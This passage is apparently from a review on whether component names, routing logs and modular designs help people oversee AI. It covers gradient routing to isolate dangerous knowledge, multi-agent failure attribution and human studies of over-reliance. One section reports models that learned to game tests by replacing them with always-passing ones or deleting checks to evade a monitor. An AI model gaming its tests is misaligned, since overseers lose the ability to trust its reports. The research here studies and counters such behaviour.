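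Other researchers have varied the type of expert. Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues combined decision trees with a linear assigner in *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). Chatterjee, Dey and Bose added two kinds of statistical classifier in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), so each region of the data can have the type of model that suits it. They report accuracy competitive with random forests, which combine many trees and are much harder to read.

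These systems work on data whose columns already have meanings, such as income or the number of customers. A linear formula over the thousands of numbers that represent a token would be just as exact, but nobody could interpret it. Ismail and colleagues left text and images to future work.

### Deciding during training what each part learns

Developers can give part of a language model a specific job by controlling which examples it learns from. Training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on an example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to block some of these changes. An example labelled "virology", for instance, may change only the parameters set aside for virology.

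In one experiment, researchers trained a language model so that learning to predict the word "California" could change only the parts of certain layers that write to one chosen number in the token's vector. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not treated specially. They call this effect absorption. Once a part of the model has learned something from labelled examples, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same thing.

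Absorption is useful because developers can rarely label everything. It also means a part's contents can be broader than its label. For example, the number labeled "California" also involves Oregon.

The researchers also trained an agent with two experts in a small grid world, where it could walk to a diamond or to a ghost. In some episodes, but not all, the training software could identify the square that the agent reached, and in those episodes only the matching expert learned. When the researchers used the diamond expert alone, the agent headed for diamonds, even in places where nobody could check which square it had reached.

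Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a language model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In each layer, a large core network always runs, and the output is

$$E_{\text{core}}(x)+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. During training, the label on the text determines which module runs. A virology text always changes the virology module, but in the main experiment it changed the shared parameters only about half the time. Once training is over, the developer chooses which modules to switch on for each group of users.

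A module that is switched on runs on every token, even in an answer about cooking. The entry "virology module on" therefore shows that the model could draw on the module, but not whether it did. To find out, a developer could regenerate the answer with the module off and compare the two. Cloud and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when a module of this kind becomes strongly active.

### Whether removing the part removes the ability

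In the 2024 experiments, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and assigned 20 words related to virology to a small region of it. Deleting the region raised the model's loss by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The removal looked selective only after 32 steps of repair training on web text. After brief retraining on two biology examples, the loss on biology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for web text.

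A high loss after deletion doesn't prove that an ability is gone, because the knowledge may remain elsewhere in a form the model no longer uses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested for remaining knowledge by measuring how fast a model relearns. They trained a model on Wikipedia with biology confined to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer, deleted those parts, and then retrained it on biology.

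| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Conventional unlearning after training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Deleting the assigned parts | 350 |

By this test, deletion worked about as well as never showing the model the articles. The model was also somewhat worse on general topics than the models trained on filtered data, so a slight overall weakness may explain part of the delay.

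They measured absorption directly by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount.

Roland and colleagues measure a model's abilities against those of a comparison model trained on all the data. A compute ratio of 0.60 means a model predicts a topic as well as the comparison model did after 60% of its training. With labels on only half the data, switching off the modules gave a ratio of 0.60 for the removed subjects. A model trained without the labelled texts had a ratio of 0.85, because it learned the subjects from the unlabelled texts. The researchers removed the labels at random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss texts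 that are hard to recognise.

Removal is never complete, because general text teaches a model something about every subject. In an experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen any about deadlines still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, compared with 0.61 for a model with its deadline module off. Roland and colleagues also point out that larger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, though they fall further behind a fully trained model of the same size.

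Gradient routing can isolate unwanted behaviour as well as knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on number puzzles that it could win by cheating. The model had to return both a solution and the code that tested it, so it could replace the test with one that always passes. A monitor detected only this trick. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model learned instead to delete one of the test's checks, which it did in about 26% of attempts.

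Their own method did not penalize detected cheating, but allowed it to change only one of two added sets of parameters. The model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts before they deleted that set, and hardly cheated at all afterwards. Without this restriction, deleting the same set left cheating at about 22%, so the deletion alone can't explain the result.

This experiment provides less evidence about undetected cheating, which hardly appeared during training because the model already had an easy way to win. In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, some undetected cheating appeared, and deletion reduced it too. Ward and colleagues warn that deletion can fail if what the set learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to other kinds.

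These experiments all show that a part is necessary for an ability, as the lesion experiment did for the *Donkey Kong* transistors. The evidence here is stronger because the developers chose the part in advance and tested it on many texts. Roland and colleagues also found that gradually turning a module back up restored performance on its subject without affecting general performance. But none of this shows how the module answers a question about viruses, or whether a particular answer is right.

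### Accuracy and scale

The loss of accuracy from making a model readable was clearest when Ismail and colleagues forecast sales for a chain of shops. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Assigner | Experts | Cases with a readable expert | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One neural network | 0% | 458 |
| None | One linear formula | 100% | 1,499 |
| Linear | Linear formulas | 100% | 1,299 |
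| Linear | Small trees | 100% | 821 |
| Neural network | Small trees | 100% | 548 |
| Neural network | Small trees and a neural network | 43% | 452 |

The best fully readable system had nearly twice the error of the neural network. Using a neural assigner removed most of the difference, but made the reasons for choosing an expert unreadable. The last system was as accurate as the neural network alone, but for 57% of cases its log would only identify a neural network as the active component. In time-series forecasting, the fully readable version was the best or joint best in 16 of 27 comparisons. Those tasks suited simple models, since a single linear formula beat every neural network on several of the datasets.

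Other designs have smaller drawbacks. CoCo's reward models were 0.9 and 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the older method's on the two datasets. The model with a similarity-based router had a perplexity of 33.9, compared with 32.8 for an ordinary router (lower is better). Shilov and colleagues estimate that confining biology to a few parts of the model made training 5% to 6% less efficient. Ward and colleagues report that their method often does worse at the intended task than penalising detected cheating, partly because useful skills can end up in the parameters they delete.

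Most of the models are small. CoCo's 20 experts are linear formulas on top of a frozen language model with three billion parameters, and the model with two-vector experts has at most 84 million parameters. Gradient routing has the best evidence at scale. Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to five billion parameters and found that switching off modules gave results close to those of training on filtered data, although they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. Ward and colleagues ran one test with a 32-billion-parameter model, which they trained on recorded examples of programming work. When a prompt told it to cheat, the trained model never did, while the original model cheated on about 30% of the 99 tasks. Without that prompt, most methods led to similarly little cheating, so the benefit was unclear.

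Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the separate modules, has not used the method in its production models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate, since making a vaccine and making a biological weapon require some of the same knowledge.

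## When several agents or models work together, does the log show which one caused a failure?

The log of a multi-agent system records each agent's name and messages in readable form, so if a component's name is ever enough to explain a failure, it should be enough here.

Suppose three agents work together to calculate what a group of 30 will pay to visit a museum. Tickets cost $15 each, so the answer should be $450.

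| Step | Agent | Message | Is the agent's own work correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Tickets cost $12 (from last year's price list) | No |
| 2 | Calculation | 30 × $12 = $360 | Yes |
| 3 | Writing | Your group will pay $360 | Yes |

The wrong total first appears at step 2, and the writing agent passes it to the user. But both agents did their jobs correctly with the price they had. A developer who blamed either one would not fix the search agent, which could find old prices again.

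A real case in *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows the same pattern. The task was to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in one quarter. A web agent downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the evidence only appeared at step 11. A small language model, given the log, attributed the failure to the coding agent because of a crash at step 6.

A log may also contain an obvious error that had nothing to do with the failure because a later agent corrected it, as Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

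### How researchers define the agent at fault

Finding the agent and the step that caused a system to fail is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating it and gave the definition that most later work uses. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

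$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause. The agent that made it is the responsible agent, and the step where it was made is the decisive step.

In the museum example, changing $12 to $15 at step 1 would lead to the right answer, but so would writing $450 at step 2 or step 3. Testing which changes would have corrected the answer is therefore not enough to single out the search agent. Someone also has to judge that the other two agents made no mistake.

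The result also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost any early mistake decisive, because everything after it then goes right. Others let the system continue on its own. Suppose the calculation agent also misread 30 visitors as 20. Correcting only the price gives $300, and correcting only the number of visitors gives $360. If each agent would repeat its own error, neither correction rescues the run and there is no decisive mistake, although two agents went wrong. (Two experts that are each sufficient for a word cause a similar problem for ablation.)

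Suppose a fourth agent checks prices and approves the $12. Under the 2025 definition, the search agent is still responsible, because its mistake came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the decisive step at the point where failure becomes inevitable. By that definition the checker is responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the checker approved the price. Both answers are reasonable and suggest different repairs, but the log is the same in either case.

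### How people labelled the failures

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. Of these, 126 came from teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled for each task, and had at most ten steps each. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a system with a fixed team designed by people, and had up to 130 steps each. The tasks were practical questions that required searching the web, reading files or writing code.

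Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had visited, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed these cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work.

The experts did not rerun the systems with a mistake corrected, so their labels are judgements about what would have happened. The written instructions they received also differ from the formal definition. If several agents made mistakes, the experts had to choose the most serious mistake, which may not be the earliest. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to pick one.

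*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single right answer as to what caused them. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts disagreed partly over strategy. If an agent starts by writing code, an expert who thinks it should have searched the web first will see a mistake where another sees none.

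This method probably exaggerates the disagreement about main causes, because experts who agree on the worst mistake can still differ over minor ones. When Chen and colleagues had experts choose one agent and one step, agreement was considerably higher, at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, people who had the whole log and plenty of time did not always name the same agent.

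Some failures may have no decisive step to find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failures of a customer-service agent for an action that had made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 11.1% of cases. In the others, the agent had stopped while it could still have succeeded, and the convention is to label the point where it stopped. On three sets of runs where this was common, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything, so high accuracy on these labels is little evidence of how the agents failed.

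### How often automated methods find the right agent and step

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model, mainly GPT-4o, read the logs. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The study's two headline figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and going step by step was best for naming the step, at 14.2%.

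Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the model was hardly better than chance at finding the step. The 53.5% for the agent may also be less impressive than it looks, because agents that dealt with websites, files or code caused about half of the failures in the runs that Chen and colleagues collected. If the earlier logs are similar, always blaming the web agent would be much more accurate than guessing at random.

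A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 6.9%. An engineer who rewrote that agent's instructions to prevent the mistake GPT-4o described would usually be fixing the wrong mistake.

Later methods do much better. EMFA, developed by Liao and colleagues, finds the step where the failure became visible and traces the information behind it back through the log. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four candidate mistakes and uses a language model to assess which correction would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that newer language models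 are also better at finding the mistake without any special method. The table gives accuracy on Who&When in per cent. AgenTracer, EMFA and the 2025 methods worked without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Always the same position | – | 12 | – | 16 |
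| Best of the three 2025 methods | 53.4 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 16.6 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt only | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

The second row comes from Naagarajan and Streif, who tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On the Magentic-One logs, always naming the last step beat all three 2025 methods run with GPT-4o. The recent methods clearly beat these rules, so they must be using some information from the content of the logs.

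The differences among the recent methods are much less certain. EMFA's lead of 3.45 points over the previous best method on the Magentic-One logs is a difference of two logs out of 58. The percentages in the last row are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 63 logs. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest step score on Magentic-One (39.3%) and GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest on the generated teams (52.4%), but each beat Opus 5 by a single log. The table does support the conclusion that the best current methods name the right agent in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of cases, and the right step in about a third to a half.

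Unreliable verdicts on individual failures can still be useful in aggregate. Even the three 2025 methods matched the experts on which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures. A developer with many failed runs could use these methods to decide which agent to work on first, but not to determine what went wrong in a particular run.

### What the log leaves out

Most of the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If the calculation agent uses $12, its output doesn't show whether it received the wrong price or ignored the right one. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone.

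They recorded 220 new failures from three systems, this time including each agent's instructions and full input. A language model that could search these records, and had the correct answer to the task, named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the system to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy to 33%.

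Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One. The method found 52% of decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan can look sensible until something that depends on it fails, and by then several other agents may have acted on it.

### Creating failures with a known cause

Replaying runs can replace some of the experts' judgement. AgenTracer gave a failed run and the correct answer to another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Starting from the first step, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and the system ran on from there. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the cause of the failure. They also inserted errors at chosen steps in successful runs, so if a run then failed, they knew which step was at fault. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which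 the researchers used to train an eight-billion-parameter model to read logs.

The replay method, as described, replays each step once, which is a weakness because language models don't behave identically each time. Suppose a system would succeed in one out of five reruns without any correction. If the first five steps of a failed run are harmless, the chance that at least one of their replays succeeds by luck is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, and the method would then attribute the failure to an agent that didn't cause it. Repeating each replay, with and without the correction, would expose most such cases.

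When the researchers passed the trained model's diagnoses back to three multi-agent systems for another attempt, the systems' performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. Feedback from two older methods that used GPT-4.1 often helped less or made performance worse.

Inserted errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple method that scores each step by its words and fragments of words. It found the exact step for 90.9% of inserted errors but only 27.1% of natural failures. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the method had 6,257 inserted failures to work with and only 218 natural ones, and the natural runs were over four times as long. But the method used little more than vocabulary, so its 91% success rate suggests that inserted errors may leave signs in the wording that ordinary mistakes don't. For natural failures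 in Chen and colleagues' collection, *ReCast* (2026) reports step accuracies of 35.7% for the generated teams and 27.0% for Magentic-One.

### Whether models contain more than they report

Zheng and colleagues asked why language models do so poorly at this task. They trained probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to identify the decisive step from a model's internal vectors as it processed a log. They used seven small open models with up to seven billion parameters. In the largest, a Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the logs from generated teams, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt, a difference they call a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

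The probes had an advantage, though, because unlike the prompted models, they were trained on labelled failures from the same dataset. A probe could learn where in a log the experts tended to place mistakes, or which agents they usually blamed, without detecting any error. Training another probe only on each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the gap these patterns explain.

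The researchers also tried to get the models to use this information. They found attention heads that tended to focus on the decisive step, used a vote among these heads to pick a step, and strengthened the signal for that step's number in the heads that produce the answer. This gave higher step accuracy than the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of log. The highest accuracy was 38.1%, well below what the newest large models achieve with a prompt alone. The researchers had no access to the internal vectors of those larger models.

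### Why repairing the right component may not help

Developers faced these problems before language-model agents existed. In 2017, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied a system that wrote captions for pictures. One component listed words for what the picture seemed to show, a second turned the words into possible captions, and a third ranked the captions. Later components could pass on an earlier error, make it worse, or suppress it. The quality of each component's output also depended on its input, which made it hard to tell how much each one had contributed to a failure.

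Crowd workers imitated a repair by correcting one component's output. The rest of the system ran as usual, and other people judged the final captions. This measures how a repair would affect the whole system, and sometimes the repair would make it worse.

In the museum example, suppose the search agent always finds last year's prices, and the calculation agent has learned to add 25% to compensate. It raises $12 to $15, and the group gets the right total. A developer notices the old prices and repairs the search agent. The calculation agent now raises $15 to $18.75, and the group is given a total of $562.50, which is too high. The developer was right that the search agent was at fault, but repairing it made the system's answer wrong.

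The 2025 study defines failure attribution by whether correcting one action would have made one failed run succeed. That doesn't show what repairing a component would do, because a repair changes how the component behaves on every run, including those in which its errors did no harm.

### When the only label is the name of a model

Some commercial systems choose which model answers each request, and their users see far less than a developer with a full log. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's announcement, the router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users who had reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the models.

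ChatGPT presented all of this under the single name GPT-5. Users could see when the system paused to think, but otherwise had little way to tell which model had replied. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been down for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Within a week, users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". In December 2025, OpenAI made the fast model the default for free users, who then had to select the reasoning model themselves.

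The router's failure shows how a model's name can mislead. If the fast model gave a poor answer to a hard question that day, a label naming it would have been accurate, but the model might have been working as well as usual. The fault lay with the router, which should have sent the question to another model. To see that, a user would have needed to know that another model was available and why the router had not chosen it.

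A user who doubts the fast model's answer can select the reasoning model from the menu, ask the same question, and compare the answers. If the second answer is better, the choice of model may have mattered, but a single comparison can't rule out luck, since either model might answer differently if asked again. If both models give the same wrong answer, knowing their names doesn't help explain the error.

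## Do people oversee AI better when shown which component acted?

A component's name can improve oversight only if it changes what the overseer does. Researchers who test explanations on people measure three outcomes: whether people feel they understand the system, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether they notice when it is wrong. An employee who sees "refund calculator" next to every amount might find the refund system easy to follow and might predict what it will pay for the next lamp. But the company loses money unless the employee notices that the $900 payment is wrong and stops it. People can find a system perfectly clear and still accept its output when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance.

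### Module names and clarity ratings

Hu and colleagues compared their module network with MAC, which also answers questions about pictures in several steps but uses the same general-purpose unit for each one. Online workers saw which parts of the picture and which words of the question each network focused on at every step. For the module network, they also saw the name of the module with the largest weight. In one task, the workers rated how clear the reasoning was, from 1 to 4. In the other, they judged whether the network's answer was right without seeing it, which tests prediction and error detection together.

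| Network | Clarity | Correct guesses | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained with correct programs | 3.47 | 54.5% (±6.9) | 96.5% |
| Modules, trained on answers alone | 3.33 | 62.5% (±6.7) | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% (±6.9) | 98.9% |

Hu and colleagues report using 200 examples per network in each task, but they don't report how many people took part. Half of the examples in the guessing task were failures, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

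People rated the module networks almost a full point clearer on a four-point scale, but the evidence that they could judge them better is weak. Only one version's share of correct guesses, 62.5%, is clearly above chance, and its 6-point lead over MAC is smaller than that difference's margin of error of about 10 points. The version that people rated clearest had the lowest share of correct guesses. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained on correct programs may learn to display a sensible program while solving the problem in some other way. This fits the later finding that modules' outputs often don't match their names.

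Real overseers would find the task harder because failures are much rarer. A network with 93% accuracy gives 70 wrong answers in 1,000. If people correctly judged 62.5% of the right answers and 62.5% of the wrong ones, they would flag about 44 wrong answers and 349 right ones, so only one flagged answer in nine would be wrong.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the module names. MAC always displayed 12 steps, more than the module network's average, and a longer display may be harder to follow regardless of its labels. A cleaner test would show people the same network's steps with and without the names.

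### What teachers preferred

*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) presents a mixture of experts whose components are named by people. They sort the input's features into groups and give each group its own expert, which reads nothing else. As in an MoE layer, the model sums the chosen experts' outputs, scaled by their routing weights. But the router chooses experts once for the whole input, rather than for every token and layer, so the record of its choices is short.

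One version predicts whether students will pass an online course. Its "proactivity" group covers how many videos a student watches ahead of schedule and how late the student watches the others. This name is more reliable than *find* was, because the proactivity expert never receives quiz scores and so can't use them. But the router receives all the features, so a student's quiz scores can affect which expert runs and how much its output counts. The paper's claim that a prediction holds "because and only because" of the named categories is therefore too strong.

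A group's name can also be a poor guide to its contents. For news articles, Swamy and colleagues sorted words into ten groups taken from a library classification. The model used the "language" expert more than any other, and the researchers suspect this group ended up with words that didn't fit elsewhere.

They then asked 56 teachers to rate, from 1 to 5, explanations from four models that each predicted the results of the same four students. The first model selects a few individual features, and the second is the one with named groups. The third, SENN, forms its own concepts, and the fourth, NAM, gives every feature a score. The overall score includes how well the explanation helps a teacher give feedback.

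| Explanation | Useful | Helps judge trust | Complete | Concise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few named features | 3.88 | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 3.78 |
| Named groups of features | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| The model's own concepts (SENN) | 3.30 | 3.64 | 3.76 | 2.82 | 3.38 |
| A score for every feature (NAM) | 3.25 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 3.13 | 3.20 |

Of the four explanations, teachers rated the one that named the active component the most concise and the least complete, even though it included a definition of the group and a chart of the student's behaviour. Its overall rating was almost the same as that of SENN, whose components had names like "Concept 3". SENN's explanation showed 180 weekly measurements for each concept, and teachers rated it the most complete.

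Presentation may have influenced these ratings, because the researchers had to heavily simplify the SENN and NAM explanations for a non-technical audience. More importantly, the teachers never learned which students had passed. They could say which explanation they liked, but the study didn't test whether any of the four would help them catch a wrong prediction.

### Explanations that name a part of the brain

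Hu et al. and Swamy et al. showed people the names of components. The experiments below used other kinds of explanation, so their results may not apply to component names. The closest parallel comes from psychology.

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave participants good or bad explanations of this and 17 other findings. The good explanation here was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one just restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that, based on brain scans, the effect is due to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This extra sentence is much like a component log because it names the part that acted but doesn't explain why that part produced this result.

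*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) recounts that brain information made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they included it.

Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people. In their statistical model, replacing a bad explanation with a good one raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.70. For someone whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma, adding the irrelevant brain information also raised them by about 0.70, so it was worth as much as a real explanation. The effect was close to zero for people with a science degree and negative for neuroscientists. (The model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount at each level of expertise.)

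The effect doesn't appear with every explanation or every audience. Väth and colleagues also asked 887 biology and biochemistry students to rate the example above on a scale from −2 to 2. The brain information lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople.

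Several findings make the parallel with component names closer. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, Weisberg and colleagues later found that technical jargon was unnecessary, since any reference to the brain made explanations more appealing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites work by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that added an empty label for the phenomenon. In a study of 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that longer explanations were more satisfying, although Väth and colleagues point to several studies in which length did not account for the appeal of brain information. Most overseers are novices at reading routing logs, because hardly anyone knows what a numbered component such as expert 240 does.

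These experiments measured satisfaction, but uninformative explanations can also change decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which people followed an AI's recommendations significantly more often when it gave explanations, even if the explanations had random content. Following more advice can improve results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but random content can't help anyone tell good advice from bad.

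### Transparent models and missed mistakes

Real information about a model can also hinder the people using it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first experiments, the formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment.

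The two-feature formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it predicted its output much better than the other groups did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On average, participants would have done better to accept the predictions unchanged.

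The researchers then presented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the predicted price, making it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less. The table shows the size of this difference, in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Loss of correction |
|---|---|---|
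| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to US averages | 750 | 0.34 |
| 3. People first wrote down their own estimate | 999 | no significant loss |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | none |

These effects are modest. Even with a difference of 0.37, if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who couldn't see the formula would correct the price more only about 60% of the time. But people who saw the formula corrected mistakes less in three experiments, and they were clearly better at predicting the model in the two that tested prediction. So someone who can predict a system may still miss its mistakes.

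Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The results of the warning support this, though less clearly for a second strange apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. With the warning, the loss for that apartment fell from 0.35 to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant. The warning itself improved corrections by about a third of a standard deviation by pointing out something unusual about the apartment rather than the model.

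The visible formula did help the researchers. They could see how much the model added for each bathroom, so they knew it would overprice an apartment with too many. A routing log might similarly help a developer looking for weaknesses but distract an employee approving refunds one at a time. A single component name would presumably distract people less than a formula does, and a log with hundreds of expert numbers per token would distract them more.

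Other styles of explanation have produced similar results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or did both. The 274 participants used the AI's advice no better with any of these explanations than without one. Explanations with examples seemed to make the model easier to interpret, but people who saw them accepted more wrong advice.

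Jakubik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 121 people decided whether to grant loans. When the AI showed the predicted profit from each option alongside its recommendation, participants tended to follow the recommendation more often, especially when it was wrong. The profit figures came from the same model as the recommendation, so they gave participants another reason to agree without giving them an independent way to check it.

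### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. A simplified version of this idea is that a person checks when

$$pL>c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $L$ is the loss that a check would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of checking. An explanation that is as hard to check as the task itself leaves $c$ unchanged, so it shouldn't reduce over-reliance.

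Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it substantially reduced over-reliance, with an estimated effect of 1.74. If that figure is in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, a person who would otherwise accept half of the AI's wrong answers would accept about 15% of them when shown the path.

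Writing out the same path as "left, up, right" and so on did not help, because people still had to trace it through the maze. Making the mistake more obvious helped most. None of the 15 people who saw the path turn blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer, although this was a small exploratory study. People also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

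In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for it in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one. This supports the idea that they valued explanations for saving them effort.

Casolin and colleagues object that studies like this one don't record what people would have answered without the AI. Someone who accepts a wrong exit might have picked it anyway, so the absolute level of over-reliance is hard to interpret. But this objection doesn't explain why randomly assigned groups with and without the highlighted path behaved differently on the same mazes.

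The maze is a favourable case for explanations because a path from the entrance to an exit proves that the exit is right, and a path through a wall is visibly wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that many common explanations, such as highlighted words or parts of an image, give incomplete information about the model's behaviour. They also deliberately used perfect explanations, which real systems can't guarantee.

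### Whether a name makes checking cheaper

If the maze program had displayed "path-finding module" instead of a path, the participant would still have to solve the maze to check the exit, so $c$ would be the same. Most component names don't make checking easier either. Knowing that a "legal expert" wrote a paragraph doesn't help a reader verify its legal claims, and an ordinary reader can't compare the expert numbers in a routing log with the answer. Agent names aren't enough either, since experts who could see them still struggled to find the cause of some multi-agent failures.

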